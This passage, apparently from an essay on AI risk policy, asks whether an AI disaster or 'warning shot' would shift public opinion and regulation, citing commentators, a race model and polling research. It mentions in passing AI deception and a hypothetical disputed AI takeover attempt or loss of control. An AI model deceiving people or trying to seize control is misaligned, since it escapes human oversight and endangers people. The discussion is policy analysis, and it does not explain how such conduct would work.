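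Other sceptics expect people to forget. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett quotes a story by Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI testing company Apollo Research. In this imagined future, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and people forget AI incidents as quickly as they forget oil spills. Stefan Schubert objected that, unlike oil spills, AI is poorly understood and becomes more powerful every year.

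The evidence partly supports Schubert. Opposition to offshore drilling fell back within months of Deepwater Horizon, but nuclear accidents changed opinion for years in several countries. However, Hobbhahn was right to doubt that AI incidents would always hold people's attention. The attack on Hugging Face, which he called a "wake-up call", had little visible effect on national polls.

Like Schubert, Barnett thinks governments will regulate AI even without a disaster, because its abilities will grow visibly over several years and people don't want to be killed. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, sensible rules for detecting deception by AI. A newer post, *Warning shots* (2026), also argues that nobody needs to die before politicians act. It suggests they would act once they realised that AI threatened their own lives, just as governments understood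 the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

Officials may react to smaller events than the public does. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligent AI, told Kahn and Forlini that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit" about the Hugging Face attack, though many Americans probably hadn't heard of it.

A third possibility is that people would notice the disaster but explain it away. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted by a commenter replying to Elmore, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person can conclude from an incident that AI is dangerous, and another that engineers can fix it. After the Hugging Face attack, Astral Codex Ten criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by how little harm it did, comparing this to deciding that cancer isn't serious because its first symptom is a mild cough.

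Even alarmed leaders might not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with human-level general abilities. In a simplified version, the winner of the race gains $V$, the loser gains $S$, and an AI disaster would cost both of them $D$. The chance of avoiding a disaster is $\pi_{\text{self}}$ if you win and $\pi_{\text{rival}}$ if your rival does. The advantage of winning is then

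$$V - S + (\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}) \times D$$

If both competitors are equally safe, $D$ disappears from the sum, so learning that a disaster would be worse than expected gives neither a reason to slow down. If each believes it is the safer one, a higher $D$ gives both a reason to speed up. A warning shot would slow the race only if it led to outside measures that changed the rewards, such as making companies pay for the harm they cause.

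*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that countries have more room to cooperate as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. It cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But signing a declaration requires very little of a country, so this is weak evidence that they would accept a real slowdown.

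Past disasters suggest that strict limits are most likely when the harm is obvious, people agree on the cause and a policy is ready to adopt. A deadly loss of control could meet all three conditions, but people would probably not agree on the cause of a disputed takeover attempt. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about preparation. After 11 September, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse.

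Many safety rules already have enough public support. A disaster would mainly make voters care enough to punish politicians who did nothing, at least for a few months.

### Why people can't reliably predict their own reactions

If pollsters described an AI disaster and asked people how they would react, the answers would be a weak guide, because people are poor at predicting their own feelings. They tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call "impact bias". When people imagine an event, they tend to leave out everything else that will compete for their attention. Someone who imagines an AI disaster may picture months of fear and forget about work, children and bills.

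Hypothetical policy questions have a related problem, because people can support a halt to AI in a survey without having to live with its effects. Similarly, people often say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real.

In The Argument's poll, voters said they would support far-reaching measures such as a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems, Jain reports. But the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that this support depends on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000 a year. "Stop AI development" is just as vague, since one person may imagine a six-month pause and another a permanent ban.

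Polls taken in advance can also underestimate a reaction. Jain gives the example of *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Many voters may not have taken the possibility seriously until it happened. An AI disaster could surprise pollsters for the same reason.

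Pollsters who ask about a hypothetical disaster also have to describe what happened. If they write that an AI caused 500 deaths, respondents have no reason to doubt it, but after a real disaster people might hear several explanations and a denial from the company.

A better method is to show people something and measure how their answers change. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* describes surveys of people before and after they saw media coverage of AI risk, including an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. The largest reported change was in support for a government moratorium, which rose from 70 to 80 percent. In most of the surveys, people also became more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on a pause.

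This method avoids asking people to predict their own reactions, but respondents answered just after seeing the material and may have guessed its purpose. The study also tested arguments about AI risk, not news of deaths. A closer test would show a random half of respondents a realistic report of an AI disaster, with rival explanations, and question everyone again a month later, though respondents would still know that nobody had died.
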